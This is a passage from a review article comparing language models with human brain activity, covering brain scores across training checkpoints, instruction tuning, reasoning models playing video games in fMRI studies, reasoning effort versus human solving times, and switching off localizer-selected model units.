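The Chinese recordings give the clearest estimate of how much of the match depends on learning a language. Baichuan's predictions correlated with the recordings at 0.198 and LLaMA's at 0.117, which means they explained about 3.9% and 1.4% of the raw variance. The 2.5-point difference is just under half of the variance that the noise ceiling allows a model to explain. Most of the evidence suggests that models and the language network share word meanings and surprisal, with a smaller contribution from context. The evidence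 for shared syntax is much weaker, even though syntax is central to the language network's function.

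## Which abilities track the match as a model trains

To find out which abilities go with a model's match to the language network, researchers can save copies of the model during training, called checkpoints, and see which abilities improve when the brain score does. A model acquires grammar, word meanings, factual knowledge and some ability to reason at different times. Comparing finished models does not easily separate these abilities, because better models tend to be better at all of them.

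### Brain scores and benchmarks across training

*From Language to Cognition* did this with eight models from the Pythia family, with 14 million to 6.9 billion weights, all trained on the same roughly 300 billion tokens. AlKhamissi and colleagues tested 34 checkpoints of each model, from untrained to fully trained. They used five sets of brain recordings: the Pereira dataset, the ECoG sentences, the six-word sentences and two sets of spoken stories.

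Two benchmarks measured formal competence. BLiMP has 67,000 pairs of similar sentences, such as "Whose hat should Tonya wear?" and "Whose should Tonya wear hat?", and a model gets a pair right if it gives the acceptable sentence a higher probability. SyntaxGym has 31 tests of syntax. Six others measured functional competence. ARC-Easy and ARC-Challenge consist of school science questions, PIQA tests everyday physics, Social IQa tests social reasoning, and HellaSwag and WinoGrande test common sense. In WinoGrande, for example, a model has to work out what "it" refers to when a trophy doesn't fit into a suitcase "because it is too large".

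The brain score stayed near its untrained level for the first 128 million tokens, rose steeply, peaked at around 8 billion and then levelled off. Grammar scores also levelled off early, while functional scores kept rising. The brain score followed nearly the same course in small and large models. As a control, the researchers measured the match with V1, an early visual area, in the Pereira dataset. The V1 match hardly changed during training, so the rise in the brain score was not a general improvement in predicting brain signals.

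Hosseini and colleagues found in an earlier study, summarised in *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025), that 100 million words of training text were enough to bring the match close to its maximum. In the Pythia models, scores had barely changed after that many words. The two results may be compatible, because a model can train on a small text many times. AlKhamissi and colleagues also point out that Hosseini and colleagues used only two models, four checkpoints and the Pereira dataset.

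To compare the two kinds of competence, AlKhamissi and colleagues used a regression with a single weight to predict the brain score from a benchmark score. They fitted it on nine tenths of the data, tested it on the rest, and repeated this until every tenth had served as the test set. This gave ten values of R² for formal competence and ten for functional competence. A Wilcoxon signed-rank test then ranks the ten differences by size and adds up the ranks of those that go against the overall trend. The sum was W = 0, so formal competence predicted the brain score better in all ten comparisons. If each comparison were equally likely to go either way, the probability of all ten agreeing would be

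2 × (1/2)¹⁰ ≈ 0.002

which is the p-value they report, and the lowest this test can give with ten pairs. It overstates the evidence, because the ten comparisons are not independent. They draw on the same few training runs, and neighbouring checkpoints of a model differ only slightly.

### Whether grammar is the ability that matters

The brain score was nearly constant after the first 8 billion tokens, a period that covers over 97% of training. Any measure that rises early and then stays flat, as knowledge of common words might, would therefore predict the score well, even if it has nothing to do with grammar. *Abstraction Induces the Brain Alignment of Language and Speech Models* (2026) describes another candidate, the intrinsic dimension of a layer, which is roughly the number of independent directions in which its activations vary. Intrinsic dimension correlated with brain scores at 0.96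 for fMRI and 0.64 for ECoG, and the relationship emerged with training.

AlKhamissi and colleagues do not list this problem among their limitations. A better test would control for how far training has progressed. *Training-Driven Representational Geometry Modularization Predicts Brain Alignment in Language Models* (2026) applied this control to another geometric property of the activations, curvature, and found that curvature still predicted brain scores across Pythia checkpoints.

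AlKhamissi and colleagues acknowledge that the brain score started to rise before the grammar scores did. They suggest that benchmarks which count only right answers hide gradual progress. That could explain the delay, but such benchmarks could equally hide early progress in reasoning.

The models were also weak at reasoning. The researchers left the three smallest out of the functional comparison because those models did no better than chance on many of the benchmarks. Even the largest is tiny by current standards, and when a model mostly guesses on a benchmark, its score cannot track anything well. As a check, the researchers tested SmolLM2-360M, which trained on 4 trillion tokens. Between 250 billion and 4 trillion tokens, its average grammar score stayed between 0.79 and 0.82, its functional score rose from 0.52 to 0.57, and its brain score fluctuated between 0.47 and 0.54. AlKhamissi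 and colleagues see this as the stability they expected, but the brain score and the functional score both peaked at the final checkpoint, so the check does little to show which kind of competence the brain score tracks.

AlKhamissi and colleagues acknowledge that, apart from V1, they examined only language areas. They expect a model's match with the multiple demand network to follow its functional competence, but say that existing recordings are unsuitable for testing this. The language network hardly responds to arithmetic or to harder deductions, so its match with a model would probably level off even if the model later developed something like the brain's reasoning systems. The plateau is therefore good evidence that the language network does not share the abilities a model learns later, but it is not evidence that those abilities resemble nothing in the brain.

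*Triple Phase Transitions* (Nakagi, Tada and colleagues, 2025) compared models with fMRI recordings of the whole brain from six people who watched 8.3 hours of films and television drama. The models, with about 7 billion weights each, read descriptions of the story. During training, their brain scores rose sharply between about 1 and 10 billion tokens, fell until about 300 billion, and then rose slightly as the models got better at answering questions about facts and common sense. This late rise suggests that functional abilities may matter outside the language network. But it was small, and the researchers focused on late layers, which they chose because those layers changed most during training.

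### The left hemisphere's advantage

In *Left-right asymmetry in predicting brain activity from LLMs' representations*, Bonnasse-Gahot and Pallier (2026) instead tracked the difference between hemispheres, subtracting the average correlation between predictions and recordings in the right hemisphere from that in the left. Although the language network is mainly on the left, early language models predicted both hemispheres about equally well. With larger models and longer training, predictions improve more on the left.

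They used brain recordings from 49 English speakers listening to *The Little Prince*, averaged together, and ten checkpoints of OLMo-2 7B, taken after 1 billion to about 4 trillion tokens of training. They tested the model on BLiMP, a similar benchmark with a child's vocabulary, and two tasks in the same format but without language. In these two tasks, the model had to assign a higher probability to correct arithmetic (36 × 41 = 1476 rather than 36 × 41 = 1486) or to correctly nested brackets. They also had the model write short texts, which another model rated for grammatical acceptability.

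To compare the timing, they fitted an S-shaped curve to each measure:

y = y_min + (y_max − y_min) / (1 + e^(−β(x − x₀)))

Here x is the logarithm of the number of training tokens, x₀ is the midpoint of the rise and β is its steepness. The asymmetry and the grammar scores rose with similar steepness and had similar midpoints, at around 10 billion tokens. The model learned the brackets well before that. Its progress on arithmetic, ARC, HellaSwag, WinoGrande and GSM8K (a set of school mathematics problems) did not match the asymmetry. Two Pythia models gave similar results on the sentence pairs, arithmetic and brackets.

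The strongest part of the study compares languages. OLMo-2 was trained mostly on English text, so it learned French and Chinese grammar later and more slowly. The asymmetry also appeared later in training for French and Chinese listeners. All three curves came from the same checkpoints, so general progress in training cannot explain the difference in timing. But the model presumably also learned French and Chinese words later, so the result links the asymmetry to learning a particular language, not specifically to learning its grammar. On BLiMP, the asymmetry tracked scores on syntax tests slightly more closely than scores on tests of word forms or meaning.

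The timing is also rather coarse, because each checkpoint had seen about 2.5 times as many tokens as the one before. The main rise, between 5 and 13 billion tokens, took about one step. The measure is also biased against reasoning, because the multiple demand network and the main theory of mind areas lie on both sides of the brain. A better match with them would largely cancel out when one hemisphere's score is subtracted from the other's. After the main rise, the asymmetry kept growing slightly as the model improved at reasoning and world knowledge. Bonnasse-Gahot and Pallier leave open what this means, and they warn against concluding that only syntax drives the match.

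### The loss of fit with reading times

People read predictable words faster, so researchers can compare a model's surprisal with reading times. AlKhamissi and colleagues did this with the reading times that Schrimpf and colleagues had used. Up to about 2 billion training tokens, checkpoints with higher brain scores fitted the reading times better. After that the relationship faded, and in larger models it turned negative. The correlation between brain scores and next-word prediction faded at about the same point.

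*Transformer-Based Language Model Surprisal Predicts Human Reading Times Best* (Oh and Schuler, 2023) had already found that most models of the sizes then in use fit reading times best after about 2 billion tokens of training. One explanation is that the models then become too good at predicting rare words. A person slows down at a rare word, but a model that has seen it in thousands of texts may predict it easily. *A Systematic Analysis of the Predictive Power of LM Surprisal* (2026) cites another explanation, that larger models underestimate reading times for names and overestimate them for function words such as "the".

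Large amounts of training text cannot fully explain why better language models can fit reading times worse. *Human-like fleeting memory improves language learning but impairs reading time prediction* (2025) describes transformers whose memory of earlier words fades, as a person's does. After training on only 10 million words, they were better language models than ordinary transformers but predicted reading times less accurately, and rare words did not account for the difference.

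A model's brain score can therefore stay level even if the model stops processing text as people do. The regression can give little weight to what the model learns later, but surprisal is a single number that changes with everything the model learns. This may be why *Surprisal from Larger Transformer-based Language Models Predicts fMRI Data More Poorly* (2025) found the same decline with brain recordings when it used surprisal instead of activations.

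### Training a model to lose the match

All the evidence so far is about timing, but Merlin and Toneva, in *When Language Models Lose Their Mind*, intervened directly by training BERT, GPT-2 and a small Llama model to predict brain activity badly. They attached an extra output to each model that tried to predict fMRI recordings of people reading a *Harry Potter* chapter or stories from a radio programme. The training algorithm improved this output as usual, but reversed the sign of the corrections it passed back to the rest of the model, so the model's activations became less useful for predicting brain activity. They also trained the model to predict the words of the text so that it would not forget language.

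Such training could harm a model for reasons unrelated to the brain, so Merlin and Toneva trained control models the same way but with the brain images shuffled, which left no real relationship to remove. They compared only pairs in which the brain score had fallen significantly and word prediction had not. With BERT and *Harry Potter*, the models for six of the eight participants met these criteria.

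On more than 200 linguistic datasets, the models that had lost their match to the brain did significantly worse overall than the controls. The effect was clear for BERT and Llama, but narrowly missed significance for GPT-2 with *Harry Potter* (p = 0.055) and was inconsistent for GPT-2 with the radio stories. Merlin and Toneva also trained models to predict the brain better. These models did better than the controls in every setting, especially on syntax and meaning, but not always better than the original models.

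This is stronger evidence than a correlation would be that the information shared with the brain matters for linguistic ability, but it is weaker evidence that grammar in particular matters. The models without the match did worse in all five areas tested, including reasoning. When the results were averaged over models and texts, the difference was not significant in any single area, though with BERT and *Harry Potter* it was significant in all five. The tests also used small classifiers trained to read linguistic properties from the activations, so they measured how easy this information is to extract, not how well a model uses it when it writes.

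### Instruction tuning

Developers often take a trained language model and train it further on instructions paired with good responses. This instruction tuning makes models better at many functional tasks, so if the match depends on formal competence, the tuning should change the brain score only slightly.

*Instruction-tuning Aligns LLMs to the Human Brain* (Aw, Montariol and colleagues, 2023) compared 8 base models with 17 instruction-tuned versions and found that tuning raised the score in the language network by 6.2% on average. Some of the larger models gained little or nothing. When the researchers trained LLaMA-7B on the same responses without the instructions, its score also rose, but by less, so part of the gain came from the extra text.

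Across the 25 models, the score correlated at 0.81 with a test of world knowledge, which seems to contradict the training study. But it correlated more strongly with model size (0.95), and larger models know more. When AlKhamissi and colleagues controlled for the extra activations that larger models give the regression, the average score fell between 1 billion and 6.9 billion weights. The correlation with knowledge may therefore be a side effect of size. Size is a less likely explanation for the gain from tuning, because a tuned model has as many activations as its base model.

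In *Increasing alignment of large language models with language processing*, however, Gao, Ma and colleagues (2025) found that tuned models predicted fMRI and eye-tracking data no better than base models of the same size. The data came from 50 people who read science articles. Larger models, up to 65 billion parameters, did predict both kinds of data better. The researchers fitted their regressions to attention weights, which record how much each word draws on earlier ones, so they could have missed changes in the activations. Larger models also have more attention heads, which again gives the regression more predictors.

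The task may also matter. When an instruction preceded the text, attention weights changed more in tuned models than in base models, but the participants were only reading. Gao and colleagues also analysed recordings of people answering questions about a Chinese audiobook. On these recordings, tuning slightly lowered the score of a model with 8 billion parameters, from 0.219 to 0.211, and raised the score of a model with 70 billion, from 0.243 to 0.259.

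An average over many brain areas can also hide changes that offset each other. Sourati and colleagues found that specialising a model for a domain such as numbers or social reasoning barely changed its overall brain score but shifted which regions it predicted best.

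## Comparisons with brain activity outside the language network

Language models' activations also predict activity outside the language network, though usually less well. Kumar and colleagues (2024) measured this in people listening to stories, using BERT, an early transformer. *Reason to Play* (Botos, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) estimates from the 2024 study's published figures that predictions and recordings correlated at about 0.12 in temporal areas that process language. The correlation was only 0.03 or 0.04 in regions that belong largely to the multiple demand and default mode networks.

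These low scores don't show that models lack whatever those areas compute. A regression can only predict a response that varies with the text. The multiple demand network responds to difficulty, and most stories are easy to follow, so its activity probably depends little on what the story says. That would make the noise ceiling low for every model. A high score could also mislead. An awkward sentence takes effort to read, which may raise activity in the multiple demand network, and a model's surprisal could predict that rise even if the two systems reason differently.

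Stories are a fairer test of whether models resemble the theory of mind and default mode networks, because they involve people with beliefs and plans, and their events connect over minutes. But theory of mind areas respond more to a passage about somebody's thoughts than to a description of a landscape, and a model can distinguish the two using little more than word meanings. A regression from the model's internals could therefore predict activity in these areas even if those internals did not represent what any character wanted.

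A stronger test is to record people while they solve problems and give a model the same problems.

### Learning video games in the scanner

Botos and colleagues used fMRI recordings that Tomov and colleagues had made of 32 people learning simple video games. The games take place on a grid of coloured squares. Players aren't told the rules and find out by trial and error what each colour does. In one game, the player has to fetch a key and reach a door, and can make deadly holes safe by pushing boxes into them. Each person played six games of nine levels, with 60 seconds per level, and later levels introduced new rules.

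The researchers tested eight reasoning models from the Qwen 3.5 and DeepSeek families. The models received the grid as text listing each object's colour and position, and played the games so that the researchers could compare their progress with people's. For the brain comparison, seven of the models received a record of what a person had seen up to a given moment, and the researchers saved the activations at the last token. They fitted ridge regressions to predict the brain recordings of 21 participants from these activations, and tested them on held-out levels. They also separated out the part of the recordings that button presses, the time, and the identity of the game and level could predict.

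The comparison systems were two reinforcement-learning agents, which learn a game from its rewards over many thousands of attempts, and a program that works out a game's rules in symbolic form. The reasoning models predicted brain activity about ten times as well as these systems in all six groups of regions: frontal, parietal, motor, visual, early visual and striatal (the striatum is a structure deep in the brain). In the visual areas, the strongest models reached correlations of 0.07 to 0.10, while the best reinforcement-learning agent was below 0.015.

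The table compares approximate scores in the games with those for BERT and spoken stories. The regions are defined by anatomy, so each can contain parts of several networks.

| Region | Main networks it overlaps | Stories | Games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Front and middle of the temporal lobe | Language | 0.12 | 0.05 |
| Inferior frontal gyrus | Language and multiple demand | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| Middle frontal gyrus | Multiple demand | 0.04 | 0.04 |
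| Angular gyrus | Default mode | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Back of the midline | Default mode | 0.03 | 0.06 |

The language areas' lead almost disappears in the games, as expected if games engage other areas more than stories do. The two columns also use different models and participants, so small differences between them mean little.

All these scores are low. A correlation of 0.04 corresponds to less than 0.2% of the raw variance. Botos and colleagues could not estimate a noise ceiling, because no two people play a game in the same way. On the first level of one game, 14 of the 21 players had made a unique sequence of moves by the fifth step. Without a noise ceiling, it is unclear how much of the predictable activity the models capture, or whether they really match visual areas better than frontal ones.

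The tenfold advantage partly reflects how poorly the other systems did, since even untrained reasoning models with random weights predicted brain activity about as well as those systems. The comparison between trained and untrained models is more informative. Three trained Qwen models scored 6.4 to 6.9 times higher than their untrained copies, so most of the match depends on what the models learned. Larger models did not consistently score higher, and the best match came from a medium-sized Qwen model rather than the DeepSeek model that played most like people.

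### What the match in the games reflects

Botos and colleagues then changed the models' input and the order of their activations to see what the match depended on:

- Shuffling the activations in time, within an attempt, a level or a game, lowered the scores substantially. The match therefore follows the game from moment to moment and doesn't just reflect which game a person is playing.
- Changing what the prompt said about the games, from nothing to the complete rules, made little difference.
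- Cutting the record of earlier moves to half its length made almost no difference, and cutting it to a tenth lowered the scores only modestly.

Botos and colleagues conclude that the match between the model and brain activity reflects the model's representation of the current state of the game, such as which objects are where, and not its planning or reasoning. Giving the model the rules did not change the match, although it should have if the match came from planning, since people who know a game's rules can plan in ways that beginners cannot. The match also did not require most of the earlier moves, which the model should have needed if the match came from gradual learning.

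The results support the positive half of that conclusion better than the negative half. The researchers recorded the activations before the model had written anything, and the input contained no earlier reasoning, so the experiment could not have detected a match with written reasoning. Yet the models needed that reasoning to play well. When the researchers switched it off, DeepSeek V3.2 solved 18% of levels, down from 65%.

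*Brain alignment of reasoning and action representations from vision-language and action models* (2026) describes a preliminary test that compared activations from written reasoning with brain recordings of people playing Atari-style games. Activations from the end of Qwen3.5's reasoning predicted brain activity at a correlation of 0.012, while those from its final answer reached 0.031. Activations taken after a model had read a prompt but before it wrote anything reached about 0.047, whether the prompt concerned actions or reasoning. The low score for reasoning could be due to its content, its length or the position of the chosen token. A person playing a fast game also has no time for a long chain of thought, so the end of the model's reasoning may not correspond to any moment in the player's thinking.

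For now, the game recordings show that models and brain areas outside the language network share information about a situation. A brain area could hold information about where the key and the holes are because it plans the next move, or only because it keeps track of them. The games also require memory, movement and predictions about what other characters will do, all at the same time. The researchers did not use a localizer to find the multiple demand network in each person, so a good score in a frontal region cannot be attributed to that network or to one kind of reasoning.

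### Models specialised for one domain

Sourati and colleagues changed the model instead of the participants' task. If a language model contains information relevant to several brain networks, focusing it on numbers should improve its match with areas for arithmetic more than with other areas. They made six "experts" from each of three models (LLaMA-3-8B, Qwen3-8B and Phi-4), one each for sensory, spatial, numerical, reasoning, social and abstract content. They made one set with prompts, such as an instruction to focus on emotions, intentions and beliefs, and another by training a small set of added weights on text from each domain.

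The brain data came from 3 people listening to stories, 49 listening to *The Little Prince* and the 10 readers in the Pereira dataset. To find the region for each domain in the first two datasets, the researchers used Neurosynth, a database that maps the brain locations that studies tend to report when they mention a given term. The reasoning region, for example, combined the maps for terms such as "reasoning", "planning" and "cognitive control". For the Pereira dataset, they used ready-made maps of five networks, pairing the reasoning expert with the multiple demand network and the social expert with the default mode network. They left the numerical expert out of the Pereira comparison because none of the five networks suited it.

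An expert that predicts the whole brain slightly better than the others would also do better in its own region. To remove this advantage, the researchers compared each expert's accuracy with the average of all six, then subtracted its lead outside the region from its lead inside. They ranked the six experts on the result, from 1 for the best to 6 for the worst. A randomly chosen expert would have an average rank of 3.5, so they defined

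displacement = 3.5 − average rank of the matching experts

If the matching experts ranked 1, 2, 2, 3, 3 and 4 in their regions, their average rank would be 2.5 and the displacement would be 1. The highest possible displacement is 2.5. There are 720 ways to assign six experts to six regions, and the p-value is the share of these assignments that give a displacement at least as high as the correct assignment does.

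Displacement was positive in all 18 combinations of three models, two methods and three datasets, and significant in 12. It was highest, at 1.56, for LLaMA with prompts and the three story listeners, where every region's own expert ranked first or second. In the 49 listeners, turning LLaMA into experts changed its accuracy across the whole brain by 0.1% with prompts and 1.0% with training, neither of which was significant.

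Sourati and colleagues reported each combination at the layer and settings that gave the best result, which inflates the scores. When they selected settings the same way for experts with randomly reassigned domains, the average displacement was 0.31. The real experts averaged 0.55, which is significantly higher (p = 0.0002), but more than half of that figure could come from the selection.

The controls make it unlikely that just any change to a model would have the same effect. One set of control models was trained on text rewritten in forms such as pirate English or reversed words. Their predictions differed from one another nearly four times as much as the domain experts' predictions did, but the differences did not follow the brain's division into domains. Other controls included prompts for irrelevant expertise, such as restoring old typewriters, and six models trained on the same mixture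 of all the domains.

A harder control replaced the instruction to act as an expert with a list of words from each domain. The expert prompts matched their regions better than the word lists did in seven of nine comparisons. In the other two, both with Qwen, the word lists did at least as well. So the effect usually involves more than topic vocabulary, but not in every model.

Because prompts worked without changing any weights, the ordinary model must already contain the information that favours each region. This fits the idea that a model trained on text learns about more than what the language network does. But the matching expert's correlation with the recordings exceeded the others' by only 0.0002 to 0.0065. The participants were also only listening or reading, so a social expert could match a social region because both respond to social content, even if they share no process for working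 out what people believe.

The evidence is far from a test of reasoning, as the results for the multiple demand network show. With LLaMA, prompts and the Pereira dataset, it was the only one of the five networks whose own expert did not rank above chance. The matching expert ranked first for the language and default mode networks and second for the visual and auditory networks. This is only one of 18 combinations, but a weak result for the multiple demand network is to be expected when people read short passages that pose no problem to solve.

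### Concepts in words and pictures

Knowledge of what things are lies between understanding a sentence and reasoning about its content. A person can recognise a bird from a picture as well as from a word, so some brain areas might represent the concept in both cases. In *Language models align with brain regions that represent concepts across modalities*, Ryskina, Tuckute and colleagues (2025) looked for such areas in recordings of 17 people from an experiment by Pereira and colleagues. The participants saw 180 concepts in three forms: a sentence containing the word, a cloud of related words around it, and a picture labelled with it.

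For each voxel, the researchers averaged its response to each concept in each form. They then measured how closely the responses to the 180 concepts agreed between forms:

consistency = [r(sentences, pictures) + r(sentences, word clouds) + r(word clouds, pictures)] / 3

A voxel has high consistency if, for example, it responds more strongly to birds than to art in all three forms, with a strong response to birds and a weak one to art. Such voxels clustered in three parts of the left hemisphere. One is in the temporal lobe and overlaps with the language network. Another is in the frontal lobe, next to language areas. The third, on the underside of the brain, processes visual input and responds little to sentences as such.

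Ryskina and colleagues used the activations of 15 models, some trained only on text and others on text and images, to predict the responses. Across 360 brain areas, predictions were more accurate where consistency was higher (r = 0.79 for sentences and 0.74 for word clouds). The correlation was only 0.17 for pictures, because models that process images also predicted activity in visual areas that respond to the picture rather than the concept. In the region on the underside of the brain, prediction improved with a voxel's consistency (r = 0.33) but not with its preference for sentences over non-words (r = 0.01).

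This is good evidence that the match extends to areas that do not specialise in language. The overall pattern also held when the researchers adjusted for differences in noise between areas. It is less certain that these areas represent concepts independently of words, because participants saw the concept word in all three forms of presentation, including next to the picture. Reading the same word three times could explain some of the consistency, and the region on the underside of the brain lies near an area that recognises written words. Repeating the study with unlabelled pictures would test this.

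Even if these areas do represent concepts, knowing what a bird is does not require step-by-step reasoning. The finding adds another kind of content that models share with the brain, closer to world knowledge than to grammar, but it provides little evidence about logic or planning.

### Changing a model with recordings of people reasoning

Xiao, Du and Lin (2026), in *Beyond representational alignment with brain-guided language models for robust reasoning*, compared language models' activations with fMRI recordings of people doing deduction tasks, focusing on brain regions involved in reasoning. The models accounted for a substantial part of the recorded activity that any model could explain. The researchers then used the brain signals to steer the models, changing their activations as they ran along directions shared with the brain recordings. This improved the models' reasoning.

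Steering a model along a direction it shares with the brain goes further than a brain score, because if the answers change, the model must use something on that direction. It is harder to establish what that something represents. The direction could reflect the content of the sentences or the difficulty of the problem, since people have to read the premises before they can draw a conclusion, and harder problems take more attention. Steering a model to treat a problem as difficult might well make it more careful, even if it deduced the answer in a completely different way from a person.

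The improvement would be easier to attribute to deduction itself if equally large changes along directions unrelated to the brain helped less, and if directions taken from the language network helped less than those from reasoning areas. Syllogisms like those Kean and colleagues used would also help separate reading from reasoning.

### Solving times and the length of written reasoning

Reasoning models and people can also be compared by their behaviour. The number of tokens a reasoning model writes before it answers is a rough measure of its effort. De Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2025), in *The cost of thinking is similar between large reasoning models and humans*, compared this number with how long people took to solve the same problems. Across seven kinds of reasoning task, DeepSeek-R1 wrote more tokens on problems that took people longer. It also wrote more on the kinds of task that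 were slower for people. Five other reasoning models gave similar results.

One possible explanation is that a model has merely learned which problems look hard. It could, for example, write more whenever it recognises a difficult form of syllogism. Arthur (2026), in *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning*, tried to avoid this by using abductive reasoning, which means choosing the best explanation for incomplete evidence. In one item, a man works at a Renaissance fair, and later the performers have to pretend that something was part of the act. The participant chooses whether the better explanation is that the man jumped up in front of everyone or that his phone rang during a performance. The form of such an item doesn't show how hard it is.

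Arthur tested 120 people on 160 items, with 40 items each, and controlled for the length of the text. People's solving times correlated with the number of reasoning tokens in all seven reasoning models, from 0.23 for Qwen3-32B to 0.55 for GPT-OSS-120B. The highest correlation accounts for about 35% of the variance in solving times that isn't noise. Models and people also tended to fail on the same items. People chose correctly 82.5% of the time on items that DeepSeek-R1 got right, but 47.8% on those it got wrong.

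The similarity may not depend on training a model to reason. DeepSeek-V3, which had no such training but was prompted to think step by step, also showed a weak correlation with solving times (r = 0.20). DeepSeek-R1's correlation was higher (r = 0.33), but the difference was not significant. Both kinds of model were trained on many explanations written by people, who probably write more about problems they find hard, so some of the correlation could come from imitating the length of human explanations.

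Several researchers have published critical replies to De Varda and colleagues. Some doubt that the correlation is evidence of shared algorithms, and others doubt that the written steps measure effort. Arthur accepts that the written steps may not faithfully describe the computation behind an answer, and cites evidence that on some tasks a model can do as well with meaningless filler tokens instead. Arthur defends the narrower claim that people and models may face similar constraints even if they use different mechanisms.

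Models and people can also behave differently when they use a similar amount of effort. In the video games, reasoning models typically needed about as many moves as people to win a level for the first time. When they won the same level again, people took a median of 32 moves, while the models' medians ranged from 45 to 88. Smaller models in particular often repeated their first winning route, including its detours, even after writing down a shorter one.

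Harder problems take longer with almost any method. Suppose Ana has 47 apples, Ben has 45, and she wants to give him enough to make their shares equal. A reader who adds the apples, halves the total and subtracts Ben's share must calculate 92, 46 and 1. A reader who halves the difference only has to halve 2. If Ana has 90 and Ben has 10, the two methods are about equally easy. Solving times could therefore show which method a person or a model uses, but only with pairs of problems chosen to tell the methods apart. Across a broad mix of easy and hard problems, both readers would slow down on roughly the same ones.

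## Switching off model units picked out by brain-imaging tests

Researchers can test whether a model uses the same parts for language and for reasoning by finding the units that respond to one kind of input, switching them off and seeing which abilities suffer. This is more direct than using brain scores and solving times, which cannot show whether the parts are the same. In *The LLM Language Network*, AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2024) found the units with the localizer tests that neuroscientists use on people.

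### How a localizer works on a model

The researchers gave each model 240 twelve-word sentences and 240 strings of twelve non-words, taken from the materials that neuroscientists use to find the language network. For each text, they saved the running vector at the last token after every layer. They counted each entry of the vector at each layer as one unit. LLaMA-3-8B has 32 layers and a running vector of 4,096 entries, so it has 32 × 4,096 = 131,072 units.

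For each unit, a Welch's t-test compares the responses to the two kinds of text:

t = (m₁ − m₂) / √(s₁²/240 + s₂²/240)

Here m₁ and s₁ are the mean and standard deviation of the unit's response to sentences, and m₂ and s₂ are those for non-words. Suppose a unit's response averages 1.2 for sentences and 0.8 for non-words. Then t is about 5.5 if both standard deviations are 0.8, and about 21.9 if both are 0.2. A unit that distinguishes the two kinds of text consistently can therefore have a high t even if the difference is small.

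The researchers kept the 1% of units with the highest t-values, which is 1,310 units in LLaMA-3-8B. Unlike a brain, a model has no known language regions to narrow the search, so the selected units can come from any layer.

### Damage from switching off the language units

AlKhamissi and colleagues located language units in 18 models and switched them off in ten by setting their activations to zero. With no units switched off, all the models continued "The quick brown fox" with "jumps over the lazy dog". Mistral-7B wrote "foxfool foolfoolfoolfool" when its language units were switched off, but still completed the sentence correctly when the same number of random units were switched off instead.

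The table gives average scores for the ten models. GLUE is a set of language tasks such as judging whether a review is positive or whether one sentence follows from another.

| Benchmark | Intact | Without 1% language units | Without 1% random units |
|---|---|---|---|
| SyntaxGym | 80.8% | 34.4% | 78.0% |
| BLiMP | 82.7% | 58.7% | 80.8% |
| GLUE | 56.5% | 41.3% | 54.0% |

Guessing gives 50% on BLiMP, so the models lost most of their measurable grammatical ability. Some were much more easily impaired than others. Switching off 46 units in Gemma-2B lowered its BLiMP score from 81% to 56%, while LLaMA-3.1-8B still scored 67% with 1,310 switched off.

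Like human language areas, the language units responded most to sentences and least to lists of non-words, with word lists and nonsense sentences in between. They also responded less to arithmetic and computer code than to sentences. Random units did not show this pattern. The researchers had selected the language units for responding more to sentences than to non-words, so that difference was expected even with new examples. The responses to word lists, nonsense sentences, arithmetic and code are more informative.

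The researchers also used the units to predict recordings from the language network. On the six-word sentences, language units did significantly better than random ones when the regression used up to 0.25% of a model's units (327 in LLaMA-3.1-8B). On the Pereira dataset, with whole passages held out, the advantage was significant only up to 0.0625% (81 units in the same model). With more units, random ones did about as well, so the information that predicts the language network is not confined to the language units.

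AlKhamissi and colleagues acknowledge that a model without its language units fails every task given as text. The experiment therefore shows that the model needs these units for language, but it cannot show that the model can reason without them.

### Units for arithmetic and false beliefs

The same researchers then looked for equivalents of the multiple demand and theory of mind networks. To find arithmetic units, they compared 100 hard sums, which used numbers between 100 and 200, with 100 easy sums, which used numbers up to 20. To find theory of mind units, they compared ten stories about a person's false belief with ten about an outdated photograph, map or sign. Both kinds of story require the reader to track outdated information, but only the first kind involves somebody's thoughts.

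The results were much weaker than for language. Only three of ten models did worse on a mathematics benchmark after losing their arithmetic units than after losing random units. In Phi-3.5-Mini, switching off the arithmetic units lowered the score from 40% to 32%, while switching off random units made almost no difference. But in Qwen2.5-3B, switching off either set lowered the score from 49% to about 39%. One of the three apparently specialised models, LLaMA-2-13B, scored only 29% when intact, on questions where guessing gives 25%.

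Theory of mind units seemed specialised in four models. In Mistral-7B, switching them off lowered accuracy on false-belief questions from 79% to 64%, while switching off random units lowered it to 70%. Such scores can be hard to interpret. In Phi-3.5-Mini, accuracy on false-belief questions fell from 51% to 18%, but accuracy on similar questions about true beliefs rose from 86% to 98%. Switching off random units had nearly the same effect. The damage seems to have pushed the model towards one kind of answer, whatever the character believed.

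Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks*, repeated these tests on 16 language models with 3 to 90 billion weights, including 5 that also take images. They used three benchmarks that test reasoning about false beliefs and three that test mathematics or reasoning about images. They compared the effects of switching off the 1% of units with the highest t values, the 1% with the lowest, and randomly chosen units.

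Switching off the highest-ranked units did not do significantly more harm than both controls on any of the six benchmarks. On the text-only mathematics benchmark, switching off the lowest-ranked units did significantly more harm than either alternative. The arithmetic units also failed a test of specialisation, because switching them off harmed performance on all three false-belief benchmarks more than switching off the theory of mind units did.

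The units that Jamaa and colleagues rank lowest have negative values of t, which means they respond more to easy sums than to hard ones. The paper describes these units as weakly active, but that seems wrong, because a unit that responds equally to both kinds of sum has a t near zero. Units that respond more to easy sums could well matter for mathematics, so the damage from switching them off is less surprising than it seems. The greater harm to social reasoning from switching off arithmetic units is harder to explain.

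In *On Emergent Social World Models*, Tsvilodub, Klumpp and colleagues (2026) used a better control and many more stories. They had GPT-5 write 1,400 texts modelled on materials from brain-imaging studies. In one pair, a player in a bargaining game makes a fair offer, but a computer glitch changes it to 1 euro and the other player rejects it. The model being tested has to say either what the second player believes or how much money he ends up with. Both versions use the same story, so a difference in topic cannot explain why a unit responds more to one of them.

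In 20 models, switching off the theory of mind units reduced performance on social reasoning and on tasks that require understanding irony, hints and other indirect language. This loss was slightly greater than the loss from switching off the same number of units with a t near zero, which served as the control. On the scale of the researchers' statistical model, social reasoning fell by 0.25, only 0.06 more than in the control.

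Switching off the units did not clearly hurt performance on general language tests, although the estimate was too uncertain to rule out a loss. It did make the models worse at tracking where objects are, by about as much as it worsened their social reasoning. Predicting where somebody will look for an object requires knowing where that person last saw it, so the units might track objects and events rather than represent beliefs as such. Two of the four sets of stories used to find the units produced most of the effect.

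### Why a localizer can mislead

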